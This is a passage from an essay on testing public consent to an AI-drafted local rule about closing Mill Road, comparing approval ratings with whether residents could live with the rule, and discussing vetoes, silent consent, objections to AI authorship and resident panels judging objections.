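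| | Could live with the rule | Could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated it 5 or above | 72 | 6 |
| Rated it 4 or below | 14 | 8 |

Approval is 78 percent, which seems to leave 22 possible objectors. But 14 of those 22 could live with the rule, and six of the people who approved could not. Asking people whether they could live with the rule would be the better test if refusals lasted longer than low ratings did, and if readers who hadn't seen the ratings found serious reasons for refusing among those six. It would have added little if the six mostly changed their answer or had misread the question.

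Ignoring dropouts could ruin the result. If a fifth of the participants miss the second interview and 6 percent of the rest refuse, the share of the original sample who would refuse could be anything from about 5 to 25 percent.

### The risks of inviting objections

If any objection can stop a decision, a few stubborn people can stop nearly everything. If one person in a hundred would block any proposal, a random assembly of 100 would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such person. Resnick gives this problem as the reason the IETF doesn't require unanimity. A proportional veto limits the damage because one person can strike out only a few drafts. Requiring objectors to give a reason also discourages people who have none.

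An objector can invent a reason, but that matters less than it might seem, because the reason can be good even if the motive isn't. A driver who only wants to save time may say that ambulances need Mill Road. If ambulances do need it, the council has to deal with that, whoever brought it up.

Some people may also object just because an AI wrote the text. Organizers could check by having a person write drafts with the same content and telling only half of the participants who wrote which. If people refuse the AI's draft more often only when they know its origin, they are objecting to the authorship rather than the wording. Their objection may still deserve an answer. "The council shouldn't let a company's software decide which plans we see" is a reasonable complaint about how the council reached its decision, although "I don't trust anything a machine writes" is no reason against closing Mill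 Road.

The opposite mistake is to count silence as consent. People stay quiet because they are tired, intimidated or sure they will lose. Resnick warns that taking a poll when most people already agree can discourage the minority from speaking. A private form with a required answer helps, and "I have no view" should never count as "yes". But the more private the form is, the harder it is to ask an objector what would solve the problem. An interviewer who keeps names from the council could protect objectors' privacy and still ask them follow-up questions.

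Somebody also has to decide which objections are reasonable. Scanlon's comparison of complaints person by person gives a standard, but people can apply it differently, and the organizers and drafters have an interest in finding the objections weak. Two panels of residents, chosen by lot and including people who would bear the costs, could judge the same objections separately. Each would publish its reasons, which the IETF's chairs did not do in full. If the panels agreed about nearly all the objections, a finding that none of them succeeded would have some credibility. If they disagreed about a third of them, the council should report those objections as unresolved, however high the approval rate was.
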